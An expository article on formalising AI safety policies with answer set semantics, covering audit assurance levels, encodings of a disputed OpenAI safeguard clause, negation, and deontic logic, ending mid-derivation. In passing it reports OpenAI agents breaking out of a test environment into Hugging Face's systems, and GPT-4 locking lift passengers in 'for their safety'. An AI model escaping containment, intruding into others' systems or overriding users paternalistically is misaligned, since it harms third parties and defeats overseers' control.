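# Formal specification of AI safety policies and their auditable interpretation

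## Written AI safety policies and what a formal semantics would add

An AI safety policy states what a company's AI system must, may or must not do, or what the company will do if the system turns out to be dangerous. Companies write these policies in ordinary prose. Specifying a policy formally means rewriting it as rules in a language with a mathematically defined meaning, so that a computer program can work out what the rules imply for a given case.

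A formal semantics is worth trying on safety policies because several parties now have to apply the same text. A developer applies it before a release, and an internal reviewer checks the decision. An outside auditor may then check them both, followed perhaps by a regulator or a court. If they interpret a sentence differently, a company can be in breach on one reading and compliant on another, even though nobody disputes what it did.

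### Three kinds of policy text

A behaviour specification describes how a model should act. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. An early list of Anthropic's principles told the model to prefer the response "less risky for humanity in the long run". In Anthropic's training method, a model interprets the principles itself when it criticises and compares answers in the light of a randomly chosen one, and its judgements then shape the finished system. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines this list and points out that a model could take the principle about risk to humanity as a licence for paternalism, protecting humanity at the user's expense.

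A frontier safety framework binds the developer and states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by the time METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under Amazon's framework, which is typical in form, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" once evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold.

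An operating policy covers one job, such as which refunds a customer-service agent may grant or which posts a moderator takes down. He et al. give a small example that uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in place of an operator's rules. They put GPT-4 in charge of a lift and told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When two passengers asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them from harm. It later weighed "harm" differently under the same rules and released them, on the grounds that further confinement would do more harm than good.

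### Who has to read them alike

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that this rating called for special safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Such safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called its own wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). According to Model Republic's critical account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue long tasks on its own.

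The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts then asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale internal use. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a September complaint by the Midas Project, which said that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. This complaint is simpler than the February dispute because it is mostly about whether a document exists. Inspecting OpenAI's servers would not have settled the February dispute, which is about what a sentence means.

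Such disputes now have legal weight. California's frontier AI law forbids developers from making misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. In November 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair business practices law (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, while OpenAI responds that every major laboratory has faced the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). To rule on the deception claim, a court will have to decide what the promises meant.

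According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only state whose regime of this type requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, such a developer must publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describes any "material deviations" and the reasons for them. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

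The company writes the rules and the state makes them binding, so a company can benefit from drafting them loosely. The Illinois Act bans misleading statements but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company can claim this exemption more easily if its sentence has two reasonable readings. The Act also requires developers to publish their risk-assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format helps a program find a claim but does not settle what the claim means.

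Elsewhere the duties are lighter. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but the federal proposals for mandatory audits have yet to pass, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the emerging rules. In September 2026 California signed two further bills, which regulate auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors must register from 2029 and may seek a state credential, but developers do not have to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's law, notes that it is still open how detailed a company's framework should be. Some companies are already arranging outside evaluations. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and links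 them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What auditors would have to establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest proposal for such audits. It proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and judge its practice against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Since audits differ in depth, it defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far the public can rely on a finding.

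| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal documents on one system; company statements taken largely on trust | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documentation | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of key systems, decision records, staff interviews | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
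| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and higher levels several million a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI.

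These levels grade the evidence for a finding but don't settle how to interpret the rule. A sample AAL-2 conclusion is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". In the Codex dispute, an auditor with AAL-4 access to every log at OpenAI would still have had to decide whether a High rating alone triggered the gate. Brundage and colleagues ask for audit procedures that are automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and such procedures need rules that give the same result whoever applies them.

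### Syntax, semantics, encoding, verdict

A formal language has a syntax, which determines which strings of symbols count as rules, and a semantics, which defines mathematically which conclusions follow from a set of rules and facts. Two languages can share most of their syntax but differ in semantics, so the same lines can yield different conclusions. The main candidate for safety policies is answer set semantics, which defines the meaning of a set of rules as one or more "answer sets". Each answer set is a collection of conclusions that the rules support. A program called a solver computes these sets.

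An encoding is one possible translation of a policy text into formal rules. A verdict is the conclusion about a case, which can be breach, no breach, or undetermined. Once the encoding, the semantics and the facts are fixed, a program can compute the verdict, and any two auditors who run it must get the same result. But no solver can establish from the rules alone whether the encoding is faithful, meaning that it gives the verdict the text was meant to give in every case.

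With these terms it is possible to say exactly what it means for two people to read a policy identically. Let $C$ be the set of possible cases. A case records, for every term in the policy, whether it is established as true, established as false, or open. A reading is then a function that assigns a verdict to each case, and two readings $f$ and $g$ are identical when

$$f(c) = g(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

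This condition is far stronger than agreement on the wording. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same text but interpreted it differently. It is also stronger than agreement on every case so far, because the next release may be the first case where two interpretations differ. However, two encodings that look nothing alike still count as identical if their verdicts never differ.

### Where two readers can part

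The following sentence is simplified from the Codex dispute and is not OpenAI's wording: "The developer must put misalignment safeguards in place for models with High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy." Two careful readers can disagree about how to translate it into rules, which logic to use, which of several answer sets to choose, and whether the facts fit its terms.

Translation comes first. The word "and" may demand both properties of one model. It may also join two groups of models, as on a sign that reserves seats for passengers with crutches and small children, where few people would insist on both. In a logic program, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", the joint reading is

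`violation :- high_cyber, autonomy, not safeguards.`

and the separate reading takes two rules:

`violation :- high_cyber, not safeguards.`
`violation :- autonomy, not safeguards.`

With the safeguards in place, neither encoding yields a violation. Without them, the verdicts are these:

| High cyber capability | Long-range autonomy | Joint reading | Separate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | violation | violation |
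| yes | no | none | violation |
| no | yes | none | violation |
| no | no | none | none |

Three true-or-false terms give eight cases, and the readings agree on six. Auditors who had only seen models with both properties or with neither would think they understood the policy the same way. Writing the rules formally reveals the difference, and a solver can search for a case where two encodings disagree. Only the company, or whoever has authority over the text, can say which encoding the company meant.

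Suppose now that everyone accepts the joint reading, and takes it to state exactly when a violation occurs. A model is rated High, it lacks the safeguards, and nobody has established whether it has long-range autonomy. This is close to the real situation, since by Model Republic's account OpenAI says that it has no robust way to measure that capability. In classical logic neither "violation" nor "no violation" follows, and the verdict is undetermined. Answer set semantics uses default negation, under which "not p" holds whenever p cannot be derived. The program cannot derive autonomy, so it cannot derive a violation, and a developer that never ran the test comes out clean. A drafter who dislikes that result can use strong negation, written "-p", which holds only when p is shown to be false:

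`violation :- high_cyber, not -autonomy, not safeguards.`

Now the developer is in breach until it shows that the model lacks autonomy. The choice determines who carries the burden of proof, and it is rarely settled in English prose. Formalisation is most useful here, because specifying the policy's semantics settles the question. The problem is also larger than the table suggests. If each of the three terms may also be open, there are 27 cases, and readers who agree on the eight fully settled ones can still differ on the other nineteen.

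Readers who share an encoding and a logic may still reach different verdicts. When the autonomy question is open, adding to the joint rule a second rule, that every model either has long-range autonomy or lacks it, gives the program two answer sets. One contains autonomy and a violation, and the other contains neither. A sceptical reader accepts only what is true in every answer set and concludes that no violation has been shown. A credulous reader accepts what is true in at least one and concludes that there may well be a violation. A company defending itself will prefer the sceptical standard, while a regulator deciding whether to hold up a launch has some reason to prefer the credulous one. A policy can also settle this disagreement by stating which standard applies to which decision. The disagreement never arises when a set of rules has exactly one answer set, as many do.

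Someone must still decide how the terms apply to actual cases. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its published safety report on the model, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as having High cybersecurity capability without definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. So `high_cyber` is true if the term covers any model the company treats as High, and undecided if it covers only models that have reached that level. The term "safeguards" is no easier to apply. According to Model Republic, OpenAI conceded in the same report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard the framework required.

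Philosophers of law say that a term has open texture when its definition does not settle how it applies to new cases. Terms within a single text can vary widely in how open they are. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers that anyone can apply, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. But the definition also depends on whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, and whether it acted with "no meaningful human oversight". Drafters can narrow such terms. In the wording that METR collected in March 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons assistance was whether a model could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training. This was judged by comparing what they could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. An evaluator can tell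 from this which experiment to run, but not how large a difference is significant.

A solver accepts the facts it is given, so formalisation addresses open texture only indirectly, by requiring each judgement to be recorded under a named term where an auditor can find and contest it. It is not obvious that drafters should go further. In its framework, as quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. He et al. make a similar case from law, where legislators often use broad language so that it can fit circumstances they cannot foresee. But they add that legislators can do this because courts follow precedent and higher courts correct lower ones, which keeps interpretations of a broad term from diverging. They found nothing comparable in the AI training methods they examined.

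## Answer set semantics worked through on a small release policy

Suppose a company's release policy consists of two sentences: "Staff may deploy internal research models. Staff may not deploy models over the capability threshold." The company has an internal research model, m, that exceeds the threshold. The first sentence allows staff to deploy m, the second forbids it, and the policy gives neither sentence priority. Once someone encodes the policy, answer set semantics determines exactly what follows from it.

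### Rules, facts and the reduct

The building blocks are atoms, which are simple statements such as "m is a research model". A rule has the form

$$a \leftarrow b_1, \dots, b_m, \text{not } c_1, \dots, \text{not } c_n$$

where every letter stands for an atom. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, a tutorial on the subject, explain the rule roughly as follows: a holds if all the b's hold and the program gives no way to derive any of the c's. The "not" is default negation. A fact is a rule with nothing to the right of the arrow, and a program is a finite set of rules. In typed programs ":-" replaces the arrow. Real programs also use variables, so that one line covers every model a company owns, and the solver replaces each such line with one copy per model.

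Programs without "not" are easy to interpret. Start from the facts, add the conclusion of every rule whose conditions already hold, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the least model, the smallest set of atoms that satisfies all the rules. It contains nothing that rests only on itself. Take two rules by which the safety team approves whatever the security team has approved, and the other way round:

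```
safety_ok(m) :- security_ok(m).
security_ok(m) :- safety_ok(m).
```

The least model contains neither approval. Classical logic also allows a model in which both hold, since that breaks neither rule. The stricter result is right for a release policy, because two teams that each relied on the other have not approved anything.

Default negation complicates matters, because whether "not deny" holds depends on conclusions that the program has yet to reach. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, dealt with this by guessing the outcome first and testing the guess afterwards. Take a program P and a candidate set of atoms S. The reduct of P, written $P^S$, is what remains after two steps:

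1. Delete every rule that contains "not c" for some c in S.
2. Delete every remaining "not c" from the other rules.

The first step removes rules that cannot apply if S is right, and the second removes conditions that hold automatically if S is right. The reduct contains no negation, so it has a least model. S is an answer set, or stable model, exactly when

$$S = \mathrm{LM}(P^S)$$

where LM stands for the least model. Someone who assumes S and then works through the rules must end up with S again, with nothing missing and nothing left over.

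### Four candidates, two answer sets

Here is one encoding of the release policy, with the two facts about m:

```
research(m).
crosses(m).
permit(m) :- research(m), not deny(m).
deny(m) :- crosses(m), not permit(m).
```

The encoder has made both sentences defeasible, so the permission and the prohibition each hold unless the other does. This is a fair reading of a text that gives neither sentence precedence. "Permit" and "deny" are ordinary atoms here, although logics of obligation have special rules for such words.

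The four atoms form sixteen possible sets. The reduct always keeps the two facts, so a set that lacks either of them cannot be an answer set. That leaves four candidates, which differ only in whether they contain permit(m) and deny(m).

| Candidate: the two facts and | Permit rule in the reduct | Deny rule in the reduct | Least model: the two facts and | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | permit(m) :- research(m) | deny(m) :- crosses(m) | permit(m), deny(m) | no |
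| permit(m) | permit(m) :- research(m) | gone | permit(m) | yes |
| deny(m) | gone | deny(m) :- crosses(m) | deny(m) | yes |
| permit(m), deny(m) | gone | gone | nothing else | no |

In the first row the candidate contains neither conclusion, so both rules lose their "not" conditions and both conclusions follow, which contradicts the candidate. In the last row the candidate contains both conclusions, so both rules are removed and neither conclusion can be derived. In each of the two middle rows, the derived conclusion matches the candidate. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets, one in which staff may deploy m and one in which they may not.

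*Neural Decision–Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Inoue and Moriyama, 2026) gives a different procedure that leads to the same two sets and shows where the choice between them enters. The procedure starts with whatever follows without any assumption, which here is the two facts. It then picks an undecided atom, assumes it is false, derives what follows, and repeats until no atom is undecided. A run succeeds if it never derives an atom it had assumed false, and the paper proves that the successful runs yield exactly the answer sets. In this policy, permit(m) follows if deny(m) is assumed false first, and deny(m) follows if permit(m) is assumed false first. The policy does not specify which to assume first.

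### Getting a verdict from two answer sets

The semantics in Gelfond and Lifschitz's 1988 paper covered only programs with exactly one stable model, so it would have given this program no interpretation. They remarked that when two stable models mirror each other, there is hardly a reasonable way to choose between them. Having several answer sets became useful once researchers began to treat each one as a solution to a search problem, an approach that Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński trace to two papers from 1999. Any answer set will do for drawing up a timetable, but not for an audit, because the company and its critics both have to accept the same verdict.

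A sceptical auditor reports only what every answer set contains, which here is the two facts. She cannot report that staff may deploy m, or that they may not. Whether deploying m is a breach then depends on a background rule that the policy does not contain. It is a breach if staff need an established permission for every deployment, but not if they may do anything that has not been shown to be prohibited. An instruction to report sceptical conclusions is therefore incomplete until the policy also states whether permission or prohibition has to be established.

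A credulous auditor accepts whatever at least one answer set contains, and so accepts both permit(m) and deny(m). The company can correctly cite the first and a watchdog the second. Credulous reasoning is therefore no use for a final verdict, but it works well for screening. An auditor can use the solver to find every model for which at least one answer set contains a denial, and refer those cases to a person. She should hand over the answer sets separately because, as Eiter and colleagues point out in their tutorial, merging them into a single list loses information. For m, the merged list contains both permit(m) and deny(m), although neither answer set contains both.

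Further evidence sometimes reduces the number of answer sets. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code, where the line between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. Nobody can measure this objectively, so Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues wrote a rule that lets the solver choose among several levels of adherence, and the program has one answer set per level. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, the user adds a constraint that excludes some levels, which removes the corresponding answer sets.

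The rules conflict on m, and only someone with authority over the policy can resolve the conflict by ranking them. A photograph would not help, because both facts about m are already settled.

### Priorities, amendments and contradictions

Suppose the company decides that the threshold takes precedence. The encoder then removes "not permit(m)" from the second rule:

```
deny(m) :- crosses(m).
permit(m) :- research(m), not deny(m).
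```

Now deny(m) follows from a fact alone. The candidate that contains permit(m) but not deny(m) fails because its reduct still includes the prohibition, which produces deny(m). The candidate with deny(m) alone is the only answer set, since its reduct produces exactly that candidate. If the company had ranked the research exemption first, the corresponding change to the exemption would have left only the answer set with permit(m).

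The priority works because a reader of the new program can settle "deny" completely before turning to "permit", and no conclusion depends on its own negation through other rules. Logicians call such a program stratified, and Eiter and colleagues' tutorial gives the theorem that every stratified program has exactly one answer set. A drafter can therefore guarantee a single outcome by checking the structure of the rules, without running any cases. AOPL, a policy language built on answer set programming, calls policies with a single outcome categorical.

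The prioritised program yields permit(m) as long as m stays under the threshold. When an evaluation puts m over the threshold and someone adds crosses(m), the program no longer yields permit(m). Classical logic never withdraws a conclusion when premises are added, so a policy with exceptions needs nonmonotonic reasoning, which can do so.

A policy's priorities may no longer settle a case after someone amends the text. Eiter and colleagues' tutorial gives a program that selects the Science Citation Index for a literature search and falls back on CiteSeer only if the Index is down. This program has one answer set. The tutorial then adds the facts that the Index is down and CiteSeer is unreliable, along with a rule against querying an unreliable database unless the program derives that it should be queried. The program now has two answer sets, one that queries CiteSeer and one that queries nothing.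 The original preference ranks the databases, but no preference ranks the new rule against the old ones. A company that adds a clause to its safety framework can reopen a settled question in the same way, so it should count the answer sets again after each amendment.

If the drafter makes both sentences strict instead, the result is worse than ambiguity. The prohibition now uses strong negation:

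```
permit(m) :- research(m).
-permit(m) :- crosses(m).
```

Both conclusions follow from the facts, and no answer set may contain an atom together with its strong negation, so this program has no answer set. The encoder has to state the conflict in a form the solver can process. Had she written deny(m) in place of -permit(m), the program would have had one answer set containing both permit(m) and deny(m), because nothing tells a solver that the two English words exclude each other. She can add the missing information as a constraint, a rule with nothing on the left:

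```
:- permit(m), deny(m).
```

This removes any answer set that contains both, and here it leaves none.

A policy can also end up without answer sets when no two of its rules contradict each other. Suppose that staff may release m if nobody objects, and that the safety team objects to every release that staff are permitted to make:

```
permit(m) :- not objection(m).
objection(m) :- permit(m).
```

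If there is no objection, the release is permitted, and that permission gives rise to an objection. If there is an objection, nothing permits the release, so the objection no longer has its only basis. No candidate passes the test, so the policy has no answer set. Each sentence of the policy is sensible when read alone, and a reviewer reading line by line might well miss the problem.

An auditor who finds no answer sets should report a defect in the rules and give no verdict. A sceptical conclusion is one that is true in every answer set, so if a program has none, every conclusion follows trivially, including both "breach" and "no breach". Dovier and colleagues avoid this by counting something as a consequence only if the program has at least one answer set. They also warn that some tools, which work backwards from a question to the relevant rules, may return an answer even when there is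 no answer set. If a company puts ten models into one program, a contradiction about m leaves the other nine without a verdict too, since an answer set has to satisfy all the rules at once. Running each model separately keeps the contradiction from affecting the others.

### Two ways to write "not approved"

The release policy might go on: "Staff must withdraw any deployed model that is not approved." An encoder can write the condition in two ways:

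```
withdraw(m) :- deployed(m), not approved(m).
withdraw(m) :- deployed(m), -approved(m).
```

The first rule uses default negation and the second strong negation. Suppose staff have deployed m. The encodings agree wherever the record contains a decision and give opposite verdicts where it contains none:

| What the record contains | Default negation | Strong negation |
|---|---|---|
| An approval | keep | keep |
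| A refusal | withdraw | withdraw |
| Neither | withdraw | keep |

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) introduced strong negation in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* because logic programs had no direct way to represent incomplete information. With strong negation, an atom is true if the answer set contains it, false if the set contains its strong negation, and unknown if the set contains neither.

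Neither strong negation nor default negation is always the safer choice, so a drafter who wants a cautious policy has to choose between them for each rule. Strong negation is safer in an example that Eiter and colleagues' tutorial credits to John McCarthy, in which a traveller wants to walk across a railway if no train is approaching. With "not train_approaches" she walks whenever she has no information about a train, even if she has not looked. With "-train_approaches" she walks only once she has established that there is none. This rule grants a permission when a danger is absent, so missing information should not be enough to grant it. Default negation is safer in the withdrawal rule, which imposes a restriction when a safeguard is absent, because the restriction should also apply when there is no information about the safeguard.

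She can also settle the matter for a term once and for all by adding a rule that declares the record complete:

```
-approved(m) :- not approved(m).
```

Any model without a recorded approval now counts as unapproved, and both encodings of the withdrawal rule give the same verdict in all three situations. Treating a missing entry as false makes sense for approvals, which a company can keep in a single register, but much less sense for capabilities such as the long-range autonomy at issue in the Codex dispute, where a missing entry may only mean that nobody ran the test.

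### When two encodings are interchangeable

Two encoders rarely write the same lines, and an auditor needs to know which differences matter. Comparing the answer sets that the encodings have today is too weak a check. Suppose one encoder writes that staff may deploy m unless it is suspended, and the other leaves out the exception because no model has ever been suspended:

```
permit(m) :- not suspended(m).
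```

```
permit(m).
```

Each program has the single answer set {permit(m)}. Adding the fact suspended(m) to both changes the first program's answer set to {suspended(m)} and the second's to {suspended(m), permit(m)}. The encodings already differed, but no earlier case had shown the difference.

Logicians therefore use a stricter standard than two readers giving the same verdict on every case. *Weight Constraints as Nested Expressions* defines programs $P_1$ and $P_2$ as strongly equivalent if, for every program $Q$, the union $P_1 \cup Q$ has the same answer sets as $P_2 \cup Q$. Because $Q$ may contain new rules as well as new facts, strongly equivalent encodings still agree after any amendment that adds the same rules or facts to both.

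Two auditors could agree on every recorded case and still disagree once a new clause is added. To encode that either p or q holds, one might write a single rule with two alternatives on the left, and the other might write the pair "p :- not q" and "q :- not p". Both programs have the answer sets {p} and {q}, and they still agree whichever facts about p and q are added. But if an amendment states that p implies q and q implies p, the single rule has the answer set {p, q}, because it requires one of the atoms and the amendment derives the other. The pair has no answer set, because when both atoms are in the candidate, the reduct deletes both rules and p and q can then be derived only from each other.

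A finite test in the logic of here-and-there can replace checking every possible Q. This logic evaluates formulas in two linked worlds, "here" and "there", where everything true here is also true there. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are true in the same pairs of worlds. "Not q" holds only if q is false in both. In the pair where nothing is true here and only suspended(m) is true there, the first encoding above holds because its condition fails. The second does not, because it requires permit(m), which is true in neither world. This pair alone shows that the encodings are not interchangeable, and in this example it also points to suspended(m) as a fact whose addition gives them different answer sets.

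Software can carry out the test. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) describes how to translate the logic of here-and-there into classical logic, so that ordinary theorem provers can check equivalence. Cabalar, Fandinno and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equivalence in Answer Set Programming with Constraints*, extend the method, under certain assumptions, to programs for several solvers that combine answer sets with other kinds of constraint. A tool is useful even for short programs, because strong equivalence can be counterintuitive in the input language of Gringo, the program that prepares rules for the solver Clingo (Lifschitz 2021, *Here and There with Arithmetic*).

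For some purposes the standard is too strict. If the rest of a company's policy guarantees that nobody suspends a model, the two deployment rules are interchangeable within that policy, though not in general. Cabalar, Fandinno and Lierler (2020), in *Modular Answer Set Programming as a Formal Specification Language*, define this weaker relation as strong equivalence with respect to a context. Their example is a program that looks for a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. One version checks that each point is reachable from every other, and a faster version checks only that each point is reachable from one chosen point, *a*. They prove that the two versions are interchangeable in any context that guarantees that *a* exists.

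### Rules in modules

A few rules taken out of a logic program have no settled meaning, unlike a sentence in classical logic, which contributes the same thing wherever it appears. Whether "not deny(m)" holds depends on every rule in the program that could produce deny(m), including rules in an annex that the reader has not opened. This is a problem for policy texts because people draft, review and amend them clause by clause.

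In the modular programs of Cabalar, Fandinno and Lierler, each module declares which terms it defines. All other terms come from outside, and the module assumes nothing about them. A module for the release policy could define deny(m) and take crosses(m) as given. Its rule would then mean that the policy denies exactly the models that cross the threshold, however other modules use the result. Modules can be nested and can hide auxiliary terms, so two teams can use the same term internally without a clash.

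Verification then takes five steps:

1. Break the informal description into separate statements.
2. Fix the public vocabulary.
3. Write a module for each statement.
4. Argue in ordinary language that each module captures its statement.
5. Prove that the program people actually run matches the modules.

The modules serve as a specification for checking several different programs, including ones rewritten for speed. For the last step, the paper gives conditions under which a set of modules has the same answer sets as a single program containing all the rules. One condition is that no two modules define the same term, which would also be a sound rule for drafting in prose.

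The fourth step is the difficult one for an AI policy. The authors can prove that their modules capture a round trip, because whether a set of edges forms one is a mathematical question, but auditors can only argue about whether a module captures "models over the capability threshold". Modules narrow that argument by letting two auditors compare one sentence with one or two rules at a time.

### Leaving the contested conclusion open

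The well-founded semantics, which also dates from 1988, is another way to interpret default negation. It gives every program exactly one model but allows a third truth value, undecided. For the original release policy, which has no priority, this model can be computed with the reduct. The first round assumes that nothing is true. Both rules lose their "not", and the least model contains permit(m), deny(m) and the facts. This set is an upper limit on what could hold. The second round takes that set as its assumption, which removes both rules and leaves only the facts, a lower limit on what must hold. Further rounds alternate between these two sets. Atoms in the lower limit are true, and atoms outside the upper limit are false. Since permit(m) and deny(m) are in the upper limit but not the lower, they are undecided.

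When the threshold takes precedence, the same procedure makes the two facts and deny(m) true and leaves no atom undecided. These three atoms are also the program's only answer set. Gelfond and Lifschitz cite the general result that when the well-founded semantics decides every atom, its model is the unique stable model. The two semantics therefore differ only on programs where the well-founded semantics leaves some atom undecided.

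An auditor might well prefer a single model that leaves some atoms undecided to two complete ones. The well-founded semantics also handles self-defeating rules better. The lecture notes *Negation* explain that, for the rule "p :- not p", which has no answer set, it makes neither p nor its negation true. If the safety team objects to every permitted release, as in the earlier example, the semantics would leave the release of m undecided but still give verdicts on the release of other models.

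The price is that it cannot reason by cases. Suppose the policy also requires staff to keep a log entry whichever way the decision goes:

```
log(m) :- permit(m).
log(m) :- deny(m).
```

Both answer sets contain log(m), so an auditor using sceptical reasoning can report that staff must log the decision about m. Under the well-founded semantics, log(m) is undecided because it depends on two undecided atoms. With the same rules and facts, a company without a log entry is therefore in breach under the answer set semantics but cannot be shown to be in breach under the well-founded semantics. A policy that relies on a formal encoding should name the semantics as well as the rules.

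### What two auditors can count on

Once the policy specifies answer set semantics, the same program and the same facts always have the same answer sets, whatever the order of the rules. Order does matter in Prolog, an older logic programming language, where rearranging conditions can make a program that finishes run forever. The choice of solver does not affect the answer sets if the solvers are correct. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* reviews definitions that look quite different but are all equivalent for traditional programs.

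The guarantee holds for the complete list of answer sets, but by default Clingo stops after the first one it finds. Two auditors who ran the original release policy with different settings could get permit(m) and deny(m), and each might take their result for the verdict. They have to ask for all the answer sets, and they should compute them with a solver rather than a language model. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, tested 14 language models on such programs. The models did relatively well at checking whether a given set was an answer set but struggled to compute one. Newer models may do better, but a solver applies the definition, and other people can repeat the run.

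The facts need the same care as the rules. It seems harmless to add a conclusion to the record once the solver has proved it, but this can change the remaining verdicts. Eiter and colleagues' tutorial demonstrates it with an abstract program that also works as a policy:

```
permit(m) :- not deny(m).
deny(m) :- not permit(m).
memo(m) :- deny(m).
memo(m) :- not memo(m).
```

The third rule means that a denial comes with a memo. The last rule has the form "p :- not p", so it rules out every answer set in which no other rule or fact supplies the memo. Only a denial supplies it, so the single answer set is {deny(m), memo(m)}. If an auditor proves memo(m) and then adds it to the record as a fact, the memo no longer depends on the denial. {permit(m), memo(m)} becomes a second answer set, and the denial is no longer a sceptical conclusion. Stratified programs don't have this problem. For all other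 programs, auditors should keep their observations separate from their derived conclusions.

Stratification also affects computing time. A solver can evaluate a stratified program without variables in time proportional to its length. Deciding whether an arbitrary variable-free program has any answer set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A few dozen rules about a handful of models will rarely cause trouble, but a drafter who keeps the rules stratified gets a single outcome and fast evaluation.

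When a solver returns two answer sets for a single encoding, the encoding has left a question open, and the auditor knows where to look. A single answer set, however, does not show that the policy text was clear. Suppose two encoders formalize the release policy separately. The first assumes that a capability threshold overrides everything else, and the second assumes that the research exemption is meant to lift the threshold. Each writes that priority into the rules without noticing that the text does not contain it. Both programs are stratified, and each has exactly one answer set. The first forbids staff to deploy m, the second permits it, and neither solver reports anything unusual. Someone can discover the conflict only by obtaining both encodings and searching for a case where their results differ.

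## Obligations, permissions and broken duties in logic

The release policy treated "permit" and "deny" as ordinary atoms, which is enough to detect a breach. Such atoms help less when a policy also states what staff must do after a breach, as the EU's AI Act does for companies that discover that a system they have sold violates the rules. Unlike a factual statement, which is false if it doesn't match the world, a duty still holds when nobody fulfils it, and breaking it can create another. Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians in this field have struggled since the 1960s with contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only because someone has broken another duty.

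### How a broken duty leads to a contradiction

Standard deontic logic dates from the early 1950s. It adds three operators to ordinary logic: $Op$ for "p is obligatory", $Pp$ for "p is permissible" and $Fp$ for "p is forbidden". One operator would do, since $Fp$ is short for $O\neg p$ and $Pp$ for $\neg O\neg p$. Each situation has at least one ideal alternative, in which everyone meets every duty, and $Op$ is true if p holds in all of them. Hatschka (2022), a thesis on normative reasoning in answer set programming, gives the rules that the logic adds:

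- If p is a logical truth, then $Op$.
- $O(p \to q) \to (Op \to Oq)$
- $Op \to \neg O\neg p$

Now take a policy about m, a model over the capability threshold. Staff must not deploy m. If they do not deploy it, they must not file an incident report, because false alarms would clutter the register. If they do deploy it, they must file one. Staff deployed m. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the original of this example in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours and to tell them he is coming. With d for "staff deploy m" and r for "staff file a report", the natural translation is:

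1. $O(\neg d)$
2. $O(\neg d \to \neg r)$
3. $d \to O(r)$
4. $d$

The contradiction takes four more steps:

5. $O(\neg d) \to O(\neg r)$, from line 2 by the second rule
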